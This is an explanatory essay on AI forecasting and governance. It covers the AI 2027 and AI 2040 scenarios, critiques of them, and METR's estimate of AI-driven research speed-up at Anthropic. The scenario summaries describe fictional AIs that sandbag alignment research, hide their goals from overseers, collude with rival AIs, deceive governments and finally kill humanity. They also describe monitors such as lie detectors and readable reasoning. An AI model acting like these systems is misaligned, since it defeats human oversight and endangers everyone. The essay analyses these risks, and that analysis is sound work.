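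The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has written the two most detailed scenarios of this kind. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts how a race to superhuman AI would go, with two endings that branch from a single vote. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends what governments should do instead.

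### Writing a forecast as a story

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting from the spring of 2025 and asking at each point what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and began again, repeating this many times until they had a version they found plausible. They also ran about 25 role-play exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the result to make it more readable.

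AI 2027 was begun without a planned ending. The first ending finished was the race ending, in which nearly everyone dies. The writers then wanted a more hopeful ending that started from the same premises. It took several attempts, and they found it harder to write because they had to get from a bad situation to a good outcome. That difficulty is only weak evidence that good outcomes are unlikely, since the writers had also chosen the situation.

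Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI 2027 is a "scenario forecast". Each step is a best guess, though the chance that the whole story comes true is tiny. Kokotajlo and his coauthors are more confident about the part up to the end of 2026, which mostly extends existing trends. In the story, AI then speeds up AI research, and they think progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than described.

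### The road to the vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that can do AI research. AI 2027 measures how much these AIs speed up research with a progress multiplier, which includes progress from better algorithms but not from extra computing power. A multiplier of 3 means OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with its AIs as it would in three weeks without them.

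| AI | Date in the story | Progress multiplier | Its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 | OpenBrain hopes it has learned to be honest but can't check |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Mostly what OpenBrain intended, though it flatters people |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, rising to 10 by June | It tries to look good to OpenBrain but doesn't plot |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 | It wants to keep doing AI research and gain influence, and it works against OpenBrain |

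In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, which makes the later decisions harder. They copy it in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours, and from then on the Chinese company DeepCent is close behind.

In March, OpenBrain lets Agent-3 think in long strings of numbers instead of English. A word carries much less information than the thousands of numbers inside the system, so the change makes Agent-3 far more capable, but people can no longer read its thoughts. AI 2027 says that if AIs kept reasoning honestly in English, people would notice wrong goals much more easily and the story would be more optimistic.

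Agent-4 gets its goals the way the threat case describes. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but only where Agent-3 or a person can tell honest answers from those that merely look honest.

OpenBrain's researchers then find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes the copies better at some alignment research, as though Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing it badly. Probes of its internals also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, though the probes sometimes give false alarms. Each finding has an innocent explanation, but together they look suspicious.

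In October a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The government responds to the outcry by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The worried researchers argue that the entire project now depends on a system that may be working against it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. The story then splits into two branches. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one and 6–4 against it in the other.

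### If the committee votes to continue

OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 becomes more careful. It figures out how its own mind works and uses that knowledge to design Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

Agent-5 gains power by being useful. It gives officials better advice than anyone else can, does favours for senators and produces evidence that it is trustworthy. AI 2027 deliberately gives it no power to hypnotise people, and says the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. In November, China's leader offers large concessions for a pause, partly because his experts have persuaded him that the AIs may be misaligned. The American president refuses because the United States is winning. According to AI 2027, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have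 any plausible chance of keeping control.

In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. The economy booms, and AI-run factories are making a million robots a month by the end of the year. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, secretly agree to support each other against the humans, while each tells its own country's generals that the other side is building terrible weapons. In 2029 the two governments make peace and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The governments believe it will want both countries to flourish, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs.

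At first, most diseases are cured, poverty ends, and people who predicted disaster are mocked. Then, in mid-2030, humans get in the way of the expanding factories. Consensus-1 spreads biological weapons that infect almost everyone without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray.

Nothing visibly goes wrong in this scenario until the last day, so anyone who judged by results in 2029 would have concluded that alignment had worked. The scenario is therefore a useful warning against racing ahead and planning to correct course once problems appear.

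### If the committee votes to slow down

The other ending is more technical, and the first part of it works like a police investigation.

1. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 have been communicating. They now have to send each other messages in English, and weaker AIs read all of them. Researchers use the lies they find there to train a lie detector.
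2. Researchers isolate several copies and question them separately about their past work. The copies can't agree on a story, so they contradict each other.
3. They go over Agent-4's earlier statements with the lie detector and discover that it had mostly worked out how to read an AI's goals from its internals, and had hidden this so that it could give its successor its own goals. OpenBrain shuts it down.
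4. OpenBrain trains a new AI, Safer-1, which has to think in English. It speeds up research only 20-fold, while Agent-4 had reached 70. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without someone noticing.
5. Because researchers can read its thoughts, they can see which training methods produce the goals they want. By January 2028 this gives them Safer-2, which is aligned. Safer-2 helps them to check its cleverer successor, and so on. Safer-4, in April, is superhuman.

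OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown. To restore it, the president makes the five American companies trailing OpenBrain sell it most of their computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20% to 50%.

China can't risk slowing down, so DeepCent-2 is misaligned. It secretly offers to betray its government, and Safer-4 bargains with it. The deal gives Safer-4's side most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. Safer-4 reports the deal to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a decoy peace treaty. In about 2030, the AIs help Chinese protesters overthrow the Communist Party without bloodshed. Humans then begin to settle the solar system under a world government called the United Nations, which the United States controls.

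### What the vote does and doesn't decide

The two endings differ by two votes on a committee of ten, which clearly shows how much human choice matters. But after a vote to slow down, a good outcome still requires that the new training method work within about three months, that China not go to war, and that the people who control Safer-4 give up that control. Suppose, for illustration, that these have chances of 50%, 80% and 50%. The chance of a good outcome would then be 20%, still far higher than after the other vote.

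The last of these conditions is the main worry in *AI 2027*. The enlarged Oversight Committee has between 10 and 20 members, and nobody outside it can overrule the AIs. In 2025, *AI 2027* treated it as plausible that the committee would share its power with Congress and eventually the public, and equally plausible that it would keep that power forever. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the earlier work more pessimistically, saying it predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". A permanent dictatorship could also be an existential catastrophe, even if it provided very good medicine.

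AI 2027 does not recommend its slowdown ending. It favors the vote to slow down over the vote to race, but it rejects many of the slowdown ending's other decisions and considers that ending's assumptions about alignment optimistic.

A sceptic can also ask why Agent-4 lets the committee vote against it, when its successor easily manipulates the same people in the other ending. An AI 2027 co-author has replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, or that the committee could lock the shared memory before Agent-4 heard about the decision. He also accepts that readers may take this as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

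If the sceptic is right, human choices could still decide the outcome, but people would have to make them earlier. OpenBrain could have kept its AIs' thoughts readable in March, or kept Agent-4 away from the company's cybersecurity, though nobody in the story treats either decision as momentous.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes some of AI 2027's assumptions. It gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind, because several real companies were close to the lead by the start of 2026. It also drops the assumption that OpenBrain shuts its misaligned AI down. A company that slowed down for three months would fall behind rivals this close, and they might carry on. A committee inside one company could no longer settle the matter, so one or more governments would have to decide.

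### How well the dates have held up

AI 2027's title led many readers to think its authors expected superhuman AI that year. A note added later explains that 2027 was their single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year because possible delays stretch over decades, while the possible early dates cover a much shorter period. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that can do all the coding of a top company's best engineer was 2030, although the story has one in March 2027.

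Critics, including the blogger titotal, have focused on the model behind these dates. It relies heavily on METR's measurements of the longest tasks AIs can do, measured by how long a skilled human would need. According to *AI 2027*, that length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. *AI 2027* supposes that the doublings might keep getting faster, and the result depends greatly on how much faster.

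| Time for each later doubling | Length of task AIs can do in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Always four months | 16 hours |
| 10% less than the one before | About 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks |
| 15% less than the one before | About 4,600 hours, or more than two working years |

In the last two rows, the task length becomes infinite after 40 and 27 months. Those dates stay the same even if AIs start from one-second tasks, so for such curves the assumption about acceleration matters far more than how good AIs were in 2025. It is hard to distinguish 10% acceleration from 15% with a few years of measurements.

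AI 2027 has had several corrections. Changes published in July 2025 made the model's median a year and a half later, and a December correction replaced a graph whose curve hadn't come from the model. By November 2026, though, the authors' forecasts had moved back towards 2027.

Some of AI 2027's predictions can now be checked. In the scenario, Agent-1 doubles the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by the end of 2026. That guess, made 18 months earlier, is surprisingly close to METR's rough estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, although the two figures measure slightly different things. The scenario's figure compares progress with and without AI, while METR's compares one year's progress with another's. AI 2027 was wrong to predict that one company would pull far ahead of its American rivals.

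A wrong date wouldn't undo the main argument, since the committee would face the same choice if everything in the story happened in 2033. But the date matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do now, because a treaty that takes four years to negotiate would come too late if only two years remain.

### Plan A

AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's second scenario, says that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years and have no adequate plan for controlling them. It offers its own plan, called Plan A. The scenario is prescriptive. It recommends policies that the AI Futures Project doesn't expect governments to adopt, and tries to predict what would follow if they did.

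In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander says that America makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when they have a reason to. This rule is sensible because it means China can't cooperate just to suit the plot.

In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that prevents superintelligence from arriving in 2030. AIs instead take about five years to reach the level of top human experts. Governments hold them at that level until they are very confident about alignment, and allow superintelligence in 2040.

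- It bans rapid intelligence explosions. AI keeps improving, but not at the speed that automated research would allow.
- Companies publish what happens in the data centres that train the most advanced AIs, including their training methods. As *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains, data centres that serve customers stay private.
- Dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so that none of them has an army of superhuman AIs to itself.
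- Each side keeps the ability to destroy the other's computing power. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction.
- Governments limit the number of new chips and robots and auction permits for them. According to Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, the money pays for a dividend to citizens.

The parts of the deal depend on one another. Publishing all research would be reckless in an ordinary race, because every rival could use the results at once. Under the deal, computing power limits what a cheat can do, and inspectors can count large data centres much more easily than they can stop ideas from spreading. Open research also lets outsiders check an AI's training for secret loyalties, the danger in the slowdown ending.

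Plan A still allows very fast economic growth. According to a footnote, world output reaches roughly 200 times its starting level after the 2030s, and the average person's real wealth rises about as much. World output per person is now about $14,000 a year, so this would make it nearly $3 million. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo, describe growth as "roughly doubling every year". If that means the economy doubles every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, whereas a 200-fold rise over the same period needs average growth of about 70% a year. The two descriptions are consistent if growth starts slowly and speeds up. Even 70% is far beyond anything in economic history, and the authors think growth would be higher still without Plan A's limits.

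### The other plans

The authors compare Plan A with four alternatives.

| Plan | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree on slow, open development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Two rivals have to keep a demanding deal for about ten years |
| B | The United States sabotages China's AI projects to protect its lead | China may retaliate or go to war |
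| C | Developers have much less time for safety work than under Plan A | A problem they discover late may leave no time to fix it |
| D | Companies go on racing much as they do now | Nobody has both the time and the authority to stop |
| S | Governments halt progress, for at least three to five years in one version, and then allow it to resume much more slowly than under Plan A | The halt has to last, and people wait longer for the benefits |

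*AI 2027* contains a small example of Plan B. After the theft of Agent-2, the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but China has already moved much of its computing power to a site with no outside connections, and the attacks do little immediate damage.

One of the authors considers Plan S much better than B, C or D, though worse than A. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), they give Plan A only a 3 to 15% chance and consider Plan D the most likely, at 25 to 50%.

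A plan with a 5% chance of being adopted can still be worth arguing for. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 60% under Plan D and 20% under Plan A. If a campaign moved five percentage points of probability from D to A, the overall risk would fall by two points, a very large benefit for one campaign. But if the same effort could have moved 20 points from D to a modest set of domestic rules with a 45% risk, the overall risk would have fallen by three points, and the modest rules would have been the better cause. According to Timewell, Kokotajlo's group published tentative proposals for domestic rules in August 2026.

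### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project thinks most AI policy proposals fail a test it calls scenario scrutiny. The test is to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds. If you can't, or if the story includes unpleasant side effects that nobody mentioned, the policy is weaker than it looked.

A law requiring every large data centre to have an emergency off switch is hard to object to, but it would not guarantee that anyone used the switch. In AI 2027, officials and OpenBrain agree in August 2027 on a system for shutting down any data centre where someone detects suspicious behaviour. Researchers detect such behaviour in September, but nobody uses the switch because the evidence is ambiguous and China is two months behind.

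So the law's supporters rewrite it to give the switch to an independent inspector, who must use it when certain warning signs appear. New problems then come up. OpenBrain lobbies for less sensitive warning signs, since a false alarm could make it lose the race. Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, so someone has to test the switch without Agent-4's help. If the inspector waits until 2028, much of the economy will rely on the AI, and turning it off will hurt people the same day. DeepCent's AI also keeps running even if the American one is turned off.

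A workable version of the law would need an independent inspector, a switch that no AI can tamper with, an older AI ready to take over essential work, and some understanding with China. This is much more demanding than the original, but its supporters now know what to ask for. A plain shutdown switch might still be worth having, because it is cheap and the slowdown ending couldn't happen without some way to shut Agent-4 down.

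A weakness of the test is that an advocate can write lucky accidents into the story and an opponent can make any policy fail. The test works better if the policy's critics write the obstacles and its supporters have to answer them.

### Would governments do it?

Critics of Plan A complain most about its politics. Tóth Csaba, a reader commenting on the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues, doubts that by 2028 politicians will think about superintelligence the way AI safety researchers do. If they did, he thinks they would more likely take over the AI companies than sign a treaty that leaves those companies in private hands. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises the plan but argues that human conduct, rather than technology, is its weakest link.

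Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, answers the complaint that Plan A will never happen with "Not with that attitude", and tells critics to work out an alternative. That is a fair reply to someone who has given up, but it doesn't help a government identify which of its opponents would block the treaty. Alexander has a better defence, which holds even if nobody ever carries out Plan A. He suggests using the plan as a minimum standard, so that a politician who proposes a retraining programme or a ban on data centres should be able to say where it leads and whether that is as good as Plan A.

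Under mutually assured compute destruction, the plan would put some Chinese data centres in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could easily destroy them. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the Canadian and Mongolian governments might not want to host such targets. He also thinks the arrangement could encourage a first strike. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side could still retaliate after an attack, so neither has to act in a hurry. Data centres that are easy to destroy offer no such assurance, and a false alarm could lead to rapid destruction.

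Part of this objection seems too strong. A country could not protect its own data centres by destroying its rival's, because the rival would still have its missiles. A mistake would also mean losing a great deal of money and computing power, whereas a nuclear mistake could kill millions of people. Friedman's worry about seizure and false alarms is harder to answer, especially once hospitals and food supplies depend on AI.

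### Could someone cheat?

A government might cheat by keeping a secret AI project. *AI 2027* uses the rule of thumb that a hidden project with 5% of the computing power can do research about 5% as fast. In the second scenario, an unrestricted race would have reached superintelligence about a year after the deal. A secret project with 5% of the computing power would therefore take about 20 years, and the companies following the deal would reach superintelligence first. With 10%, it would take ten years and finish at about the same time as those companies. The published research would also help the secret project.

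The bigger danger may be a discovery that makes large data centres unnecessary. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked what would happen if a secret project found a design much closer to the human brain. The reply was that such leaps, which need far less computing power than the best existing systems, have been rare, and that Plan A shouldn't make them more common. This is reasonable, but human brains show that such a design is physically possible, and someone could well find it during ten years of research by expert-level AIs.

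### Is the good future good?

Some people would reject Plan A even if it worked. One reader, commenting on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?*, calls handing the world over to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and prefers Plan S. Plan A's authors do expect something like a handover. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of them says that once the AIs are competent enough at philosophy, people should mostly let them solve the remaining problems. He admits that getting them to that point may be very difficult, and wishes the group had thought about it more carefully.

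The case for Plan A over Plan S is partly that a complete halt can't last forever. When it broke down, the world would face the same choices again, perhaps with a stronger China and more distrust. A supporter of Plan S can answer that another 20 or 30 years would let people decide whether they want a handover at all. The dispute is about how long a halt could last. Plan A's slow progress under inspection looks safer if a halt would collapse after five years, but a 30-year halt would be worth a lot to anyone who finds the handover repugnant.

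Other readers think Plan A is already too slow. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that delay would make the world worse for no reason by holding back technology that might solve problems such as falling birth rates and weak productivity. The projected 200-fold growth is a partial answer, because before 2040 people would get most of the benefits they can now imagine. But someone could still die in 2036 of a disease that a superintelligence would have cured in 2031.

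Another commenter there wanted more discussion of a world in which AI's self-improvement slows or stalls. In that world, the inspections, permits and data centres in Mongolia would guard against an event that wasn't going to happen, and the governments that had paid for them would have no easy way to learn that they were unnecessary.

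## The case that neither extreme is likely

The future could turn out to be neither catastrophe nor utopia in several ways. The intelligence explosion could stall, AI could become enormously powerful without any single AI or plan deciding what happens, or AI could do exactly what a handful of people tell it. These predictions don't support each other much. For example, someone who expects AI to reach its limits soon has little reason to fear that a president will use an army of machines.

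### Heaven, Hell and Prevail

In *Radical Evolution* (2005), a book about genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology, the journalist Joel Garreau describes three scenarios. Heaven, based on the ideas of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, brings an end to disease and poverty. Hell, based on those of the computer scientist Bill Joy, may end in extinction. In the third, Prevail, which draws on the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, people muddle through, and history changes course in ways that could not have been predicted by extrapolating technical progress.

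Garreau saw that his Heaven and Hell scenarios have nearly the same plot, in which technology improves faster and faster and people either enjoy the result or suffer from it. In his Prevail scenario, the outcome depends on whether people get better at dealing with problems as fast as the problems arrive, so he pays more attention to connections between people than to the number of transistors on a chip.

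Adding the Prevail scenario can reverse a judgment about policy. For example, a law might require hospitals to keep enough trained staff to work for a week without AI. The law would waste money in Heaven and make no difference in Hell, where no patients would be alive, so an analyst who considered only those two scenarios would reject it. But in Prevail, AI systems sometimes fail, and the law might save thousands of lives.

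A third scenario can also mislead, because people offered two extremes and a middle tend to pick the middle. Being less dramatic doesn't make Prevail more probable. Its name also implies that people succeed, so a planner who uses it should write a second version in which they try to muddle through and fail.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-known argument against an explosion in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI will change the world over decades and that people can keep control of it without extraordinary measures. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

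They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adoption, in which people change how they work. Adoption has often been slow. After Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, factories took about 40 years to get large gains from electricity. Many owners had simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The gains came when they rebuilt the factory floor around many small motors, which required new buildings and new habits.

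Narayanan and Kapoor also stress that an AI system can perform much worse in real use than in tests. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Hospitals and regulators have good reason to adopt AI slowly when mistakes can kill people.

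This lets the two authors answer the threat case by arguing that no sensible company would put an untried AI in charge of its factories. An AI would first have to prove itself on less important work, and one that badly misunderstands instructions would fail there. That seems right about a clumsy AI, but it is much less reassuring about one like Agent-4 in AI 2027, which does excellent work while hiding its goals.

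The argument has a bigger gap if it is meant to rule out an intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop needs quick adoption only in the AI industry. An AI company can try a new system on the day it finishes training, and a failed experiment usually costs only money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the company's own research, shows how fast adoption can be. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the study, reports that the agents' daily work per researcher grew from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays.

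Slow hospitals would delay the cures that Amodei hopes for, but they wouldn't do much to stop AI from improving AI. Only obstacles in the research itself could do that.

### Why the next improvement may be harder to find

Thorstad thinks it does resist. One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He relies on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. The industry kept up that pace only by adding researchers, and by the 2010s it needed more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s.

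He also argues that steady gains in playing strength in games such as chess often require exponential growth in computing power, and that a single step nobody can speed up may limit the pace of everything else. He adds that a singularity would require very fast growth to continue through many rounds of improvement, so a few years of such growth are weak evidence for one.

The chip example supports Thorstad's case more than it first appears to. Each generation of chips ran better software for designing the next, so the industry already had a feedback loop of roughly the kind Good described, but the loop was too weak to sustain itself. An 18-fold rise in researchers over about 20 doublings means that each doubling took around 15% more researchers than the one before, even with the better software.

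But people still did most of the thinking. If AIs could do all of it, a company could get its extra 15% by running more copies, and doubling the computing power would let it run about twice as many. Thorstad's evidence shows that the difficulty rises, but whether it rises faster than the supply of researchers depends on how much of a researcher's job AI can do. That share has changed a good deal since 2022.

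### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, accepts that AI may become extremely powerful, but argues that people could lose control of the world even if no AI ever seizes it. It reasons that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function, and that AI could remove that dependence.

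It might begin with a shipping company that replaces its dispatchers with AI because a competitor did so and cut its prices. Nobody has made a mistake, and customers are pleased. As other firms do the same, wages become a smaller part of national income, so people's spending has less influence on what firms produce. AI-run firms increasingly buy from one another and can outbid households for land and electricity.

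Culture changes in a different way. People have always made the songs, jokes, news and religions they pass on, and beliefs that ruin their followers' lives have some trouble spreading. Once AIs write most of what people read, choose what they see next and keep many of them company, an idea can spread because the recommendation system favors it or because it benefits the firm that pays for it. Readers may be worse off as a result and never encounter an alternative.

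Governments need people as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. A ruler whose workers go on strike or whose army goes home is in trouble, and this has given ordinary people power even in countries without fair elections. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and AIs do the policing and paperwork, a general strike hardly matters. The government can still hold elections, but it has less to fear from ignoring what voters want. Some states that depend on oil revenue already have a mild form of this problem.

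These changes also reinforce one another. Rich AI companies lobby for lighter rules, and governments agree because they fear falling behind other countries. A culture made largely by AI makes people who object sound old-fashioned. Voters who want to fix the economy through politics must therefore rely on a political system that AI has also changed.

In Drift, one of the eight futures in the earlier table, AIs with slightly wrong goals resist changes to those goals. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if every AI obeyed its owner, because each owner has a reason to hand over a little more work each year. They reject the sudden takeover, but they would still count the loss as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

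One objection is that obedient AIs could warn people what was happening. They could, but a warning doesn't help a shipping company that will go bankrupt if it alone keeps its dispatchers. People would need to act together, through a tax or a treaty, before they lost the power to do so. Another objection is that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and still is. But most Norwegians still work, so this example only partly addresses the worry about a country whose government hardly needs its citizens.

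Because the process is slow, people can look for signs of it by measuring wages as a share of national income and the share of government revenue that comes from people's earnings. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop measures of this sort. A fall in either share wouldn't prove them right, but if AI took over much of the economy and neither share changed, their account of how the process happens would be hard to defend.

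### Obedient AI in a few hands

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power. The troops they needed did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of many people who may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need.

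They describe several ways this might happen. A head of state could order that military AIs answer to him instead of to the law. A few people at an AI company could train its systems to serve them secretly, and those systems might pass the loyalty on to the successors they help design. Or a company's leaders could keep their strongest AI to themselves for some months and use it for hacking, weapons design and political strategy while everyone else had much weaker systems.

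An AI that did these things wouldn't be rogue, because it would be doing what its makers wanted. The result could still be terrible for most people. They might get excellent medicine and a comfortable income, but they would have no say in how the world was run and no way to remove whoever was in charge. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 comes close to this.

Solving alignment can make this danger worse. A dictator can't safely use an AI army that might turn on him, so a method that reliably makes AIs loyal removes an obstacle. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want AIs that refuse to help with coups whoever gives the order, outside checks for secret loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for more than one institution. However, wider access increases the number of people who could misuse those systems.

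All of this requires AI good enough to replace soldiers and officials. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, such AI is decades away, and until then generals will still need other people. Whether they are right therefore matters a great deal, and unlike the earlier questions, this one can be partly measured.

### When improvement speeds up

Take a gain in AI to be a fixed number of points on some scale of ability. Each gain has two effects on the next one. It multiplies the useful research a company can do, say by *e*, and it makes the next gain harder to find, say by *d*. Then:

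time for the next gain = time for this gain × *d* / *e*

Progress therefore speeds up only if *e* is larger than *d*. The table starts from a first gain that takes 12 months.

| Research multiplies by | Difficulty multiplies by | Months for each of the next four gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 15, 19, 23, 29 |

The top row wouldn't go on forever, since *e* and *d* can change as the easy ideas run out or experiments start to take up most of the time.

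The formula includes only the research that AI adds. Companies have also been buying far more computing power and hiring more people each year, which would speed up progress even without AI's help. Mother Jones notes that recent gains came with huge investments of money and computing power that may not continue. Learning anything about the loop requires separating AI's contribution from everything else.

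### What METR found at Anthropic

METR tried to do that from inside a company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. According to Rodriguez, the scores covered three internal models better than any the public had seen.

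The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the rate had increased 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only one way of doing the calculation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. The document Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier figure of 1.7. Infobae explains in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

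| What METR or a company compared | How many times faster |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's models, the company's earlier figure | 1.7 |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores misleading instead. Which explanation is right matters a lot, because an overall speed-up of 1.4 is about what one might expect from a very useful new tool, while 1.9 is hard to square with the view that AI research will go on much as before.

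METR says it is confident that the change didn't come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power companies use to train models. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez says hiring, new data and a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

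Anthropic's staff gave much bigger numbers. The 12-fold figure that Cotra mentions came from informal Slack polls at the company. According to Infobae, METR treats those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The index also favors tasks with clear right answers, where AI has improved fastest. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's team had some disagreements about the result. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the project and isn't confident in this conclusion either.

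Anthropic also redacted some of the evidence. It had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR says that much of what it removed had several plausible readings, even for the people who saw it. Readers outside the company have to rely almost entirely on METR's judgment for the 80% figure. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Mother Jones reports that one of the study's co-authors received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the study.

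Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day METR published, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply. He agreed with many of the conclusions, wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, and defended the redactions by saying that the details would help others go faster. That is a real drawback of publishing them. Unfortunately, it also means that Anthropic has most reason to withhold the evidence most likely to convince a sceptic.

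The estimate also has a practical use at Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra explains that the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

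### The forecasts of 10 November

Five days after METR published its study, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) starts from the part of the speed-up that AI caused. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI explains 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues say that is five months ahead of AI 2027.

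Kokotajlo and his coauthors mainly forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They now all think it will probably happen during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also put the chance of AIs that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

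They reached the new date by several methods. One of them concerns "research taste", which means skill at choosing which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AIs' research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI adds to their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
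| Extend the growing effect of each index point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their older model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

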